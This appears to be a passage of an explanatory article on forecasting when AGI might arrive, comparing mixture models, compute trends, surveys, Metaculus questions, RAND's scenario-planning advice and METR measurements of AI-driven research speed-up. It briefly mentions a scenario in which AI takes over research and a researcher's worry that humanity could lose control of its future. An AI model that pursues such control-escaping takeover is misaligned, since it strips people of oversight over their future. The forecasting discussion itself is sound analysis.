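| Chance that no discovery is needed | Year 4, 5-year waits | Year 10, 5-year waits | Year 4, 15-year waits | Year 10, 15-year waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 64% | 12% | 28% |
| 50% | 35% | 71% | 26% | 48% |
| 80% | 44% | 78% | 41% | 69% |

If discoveries take about five years each, people who disagree strongly about whether any are missing should still give fairly similar ten-year forecasts, between 64% and 78%. If discoveries take fifteen years each, their forecasts should range from 28% to 69%. Evidence about how fast discoveries arrive is therefore especially valuable to people who expect to need them.

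The example assumes that AGI arrives on the day of the second discovery, which is too optimistic because a company would still have to scale up the method. If that took two years, the forecasts with five-year waits would fall to 28% by year four and 65% by year ten. But AI research agents could shorten the waits, especially where experiments take most of the time.

The odds should also change as time passes. If four years go by without AGI, the probability that no discovery is needed should fall from 50% to 34%, because that outcome had a 50% chance if no discovery was needed and a 97% chance if two were needed, with fifteen-year waits. A working method for continual learning or a long stall in capabilities would also shift the odds.

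### Whether anyone can estimate a date

Some critics think nobody can estimate a date. They argue that AGI depends on solving several problems in basic science, such as planning through nested subtasks, learning continually, learning from video, using data efficiently, generalizing and becoming reliable. They deny that language models have made real progress on these problems. They also object to extrapolating any trend without a theory of what causes it, an argument they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Someone who extrapolated the slow progress on the scientific problems instead of the rapid rise in test scores could just as easily conclude that AGI is centuries away.

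The warning about unexplained trends is fair, but people who hold this view may still say that AGI is very unlikely within ten years, which is also a forecast. A chance below 10% implies an average hazard rate of about 1% a year or less, and unpredictability alone can't justify a rate that low.

A long list of unsolved problems is a better reason, although its strength depends on how the problems relate to each other. Suppose there are six problems, each taking five years on average to solve. If researchers had to solve them one after another, the chance of finishing within ten years would be only about 2%. If six groups could work on them independently and at the same time, the chance would be 42%. It would be higher still if one discovery solved several of them, which is quite possible because the missing abilities overlap.

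Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a more moderate position in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They start with trends they consider fairly steady. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending grows about 2.5-fold and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion over a decade.

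Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know how much ability this growth in effective compute would add, and they think current methods could equally well reach their limits by the end of the decade. Small errors in the assumed growth rate also compound. If effective compute grew 5-fold a year instead of 20-fold, the result after ten years would be about a million times smaller. The researchers therefore warn that the mean or median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

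The median of the mixture above also hides how much the date depends on the number of discoveries needed. With even odds and fifteen-year waits, the median date for AGI is between ten and eleven years away, but it is four years away if no discovery is needed and about 25 if two are. A government that planned only for the combined median would probably prepare much too late or much too early.

Some useful forecasts don't depend on AI gaining an ability it lacks. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, though hardware and software would have to keep improving.

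Those who defend forecasting also point out that people have to act before the question is settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, compares AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. The review recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios, and reconsidering plans when particular events occur. Its suggested triggers include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both might be close, given METR's latest reading of about a week and Anthropic's figure of 26% for research that Claude leads, although neither figure measures exactly what the review describes.

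Planning by scenario still requires some idea of probability, because nobody can prepare for everything, but a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss if AGI arrived within four years. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 5%. The mixed forecasts for year four range from 12% to 44%, so people with quite different views about missing discoveries could agree to buy it. Someone certain that AGI needs two discoveries with fifteen-year waits would refuse, because that case alone gives only a 3% chance. So would someone who relied only on Davidson's central prior, counted in calendar years, which gives about 1%.

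The RAND review also recommends conditional forecasts, because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their decisions would change it. Conditional forecasts could help with discoveries too. Forecasters could estimate the chance of AGI by 2032 if somebody has solved continual learning by 2029, and the chance if nobody has. Comparing the two estimates would show how much a forecast depends on that discovery, which a single date for AGI doesn't show.

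### Current forecasts and their definitions

AGI forecasts often disagree because they are about different events. The RAND review cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question about the same event can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. At the other extreme, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested people may look back and say AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

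*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when, if ever, an AI system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

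Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has questions about when AI will pass sets of tests. The tests for "weakly general" AI include a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The question on the first general AI system also requires the ability to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

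*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then research, and finding new methods much faster than people could.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Treatment of missing discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | Each respondent decides |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, if before 2100 | Each respondent decides |
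| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 | Each forecaster decides |
| Davidson, 2021 | Programs do virtually any cognitive task at human cost | 8% by 2036 | Included in the chance of success per trial |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI takes over AI research | During 2027 in the scenario | AI researchers make the discoveries |

The medians in the first three rows don't show whether respondents expect a quick discovery, a slow one or none. Two people could both answer 2047 because one thinks AGI needs a breakthrough that will take a long time and the other thinks scaling works but takes decades. New evidence about discoveries should change the first person's date much more than the second's.

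### How recent forecasts have done

Long-range forecasts have mostly moved closer. According to RAND's review, dates based on Metaculus's criteria went from 50 years away to about five, as of 2025. In the survey of AI researchers, the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between 2022 and 2023. Forecasters who make full use of what they know shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that many forecasters were reacting too slowly. The latest dates could still be wrong, since forecasters can also overreact to a few years of fast progress.

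Short-range forecasts are easier to check. In an informal poll, about ten METR staff members gave an average probability of 29% that the time horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it passed that mark early. METR had changed its tasks since the poll, so the comparison isn't exact, but even professional AI evaluators seem to have expected slower progress.

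*AI 2027* predicted some developments too early and others perhaps too late. It originally forecast that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, but METR puts the figure at about a week. Naam found the forecast more than 100 times too high for the real research tasks he studied. AI's effect on research, however, may have come sooner than the scenario predicted. Based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because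 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

After the assessment came out, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. He may be right to worry, but his statement, as reported, gives no probability, so it can't be scored as a forecast even after twelve months.
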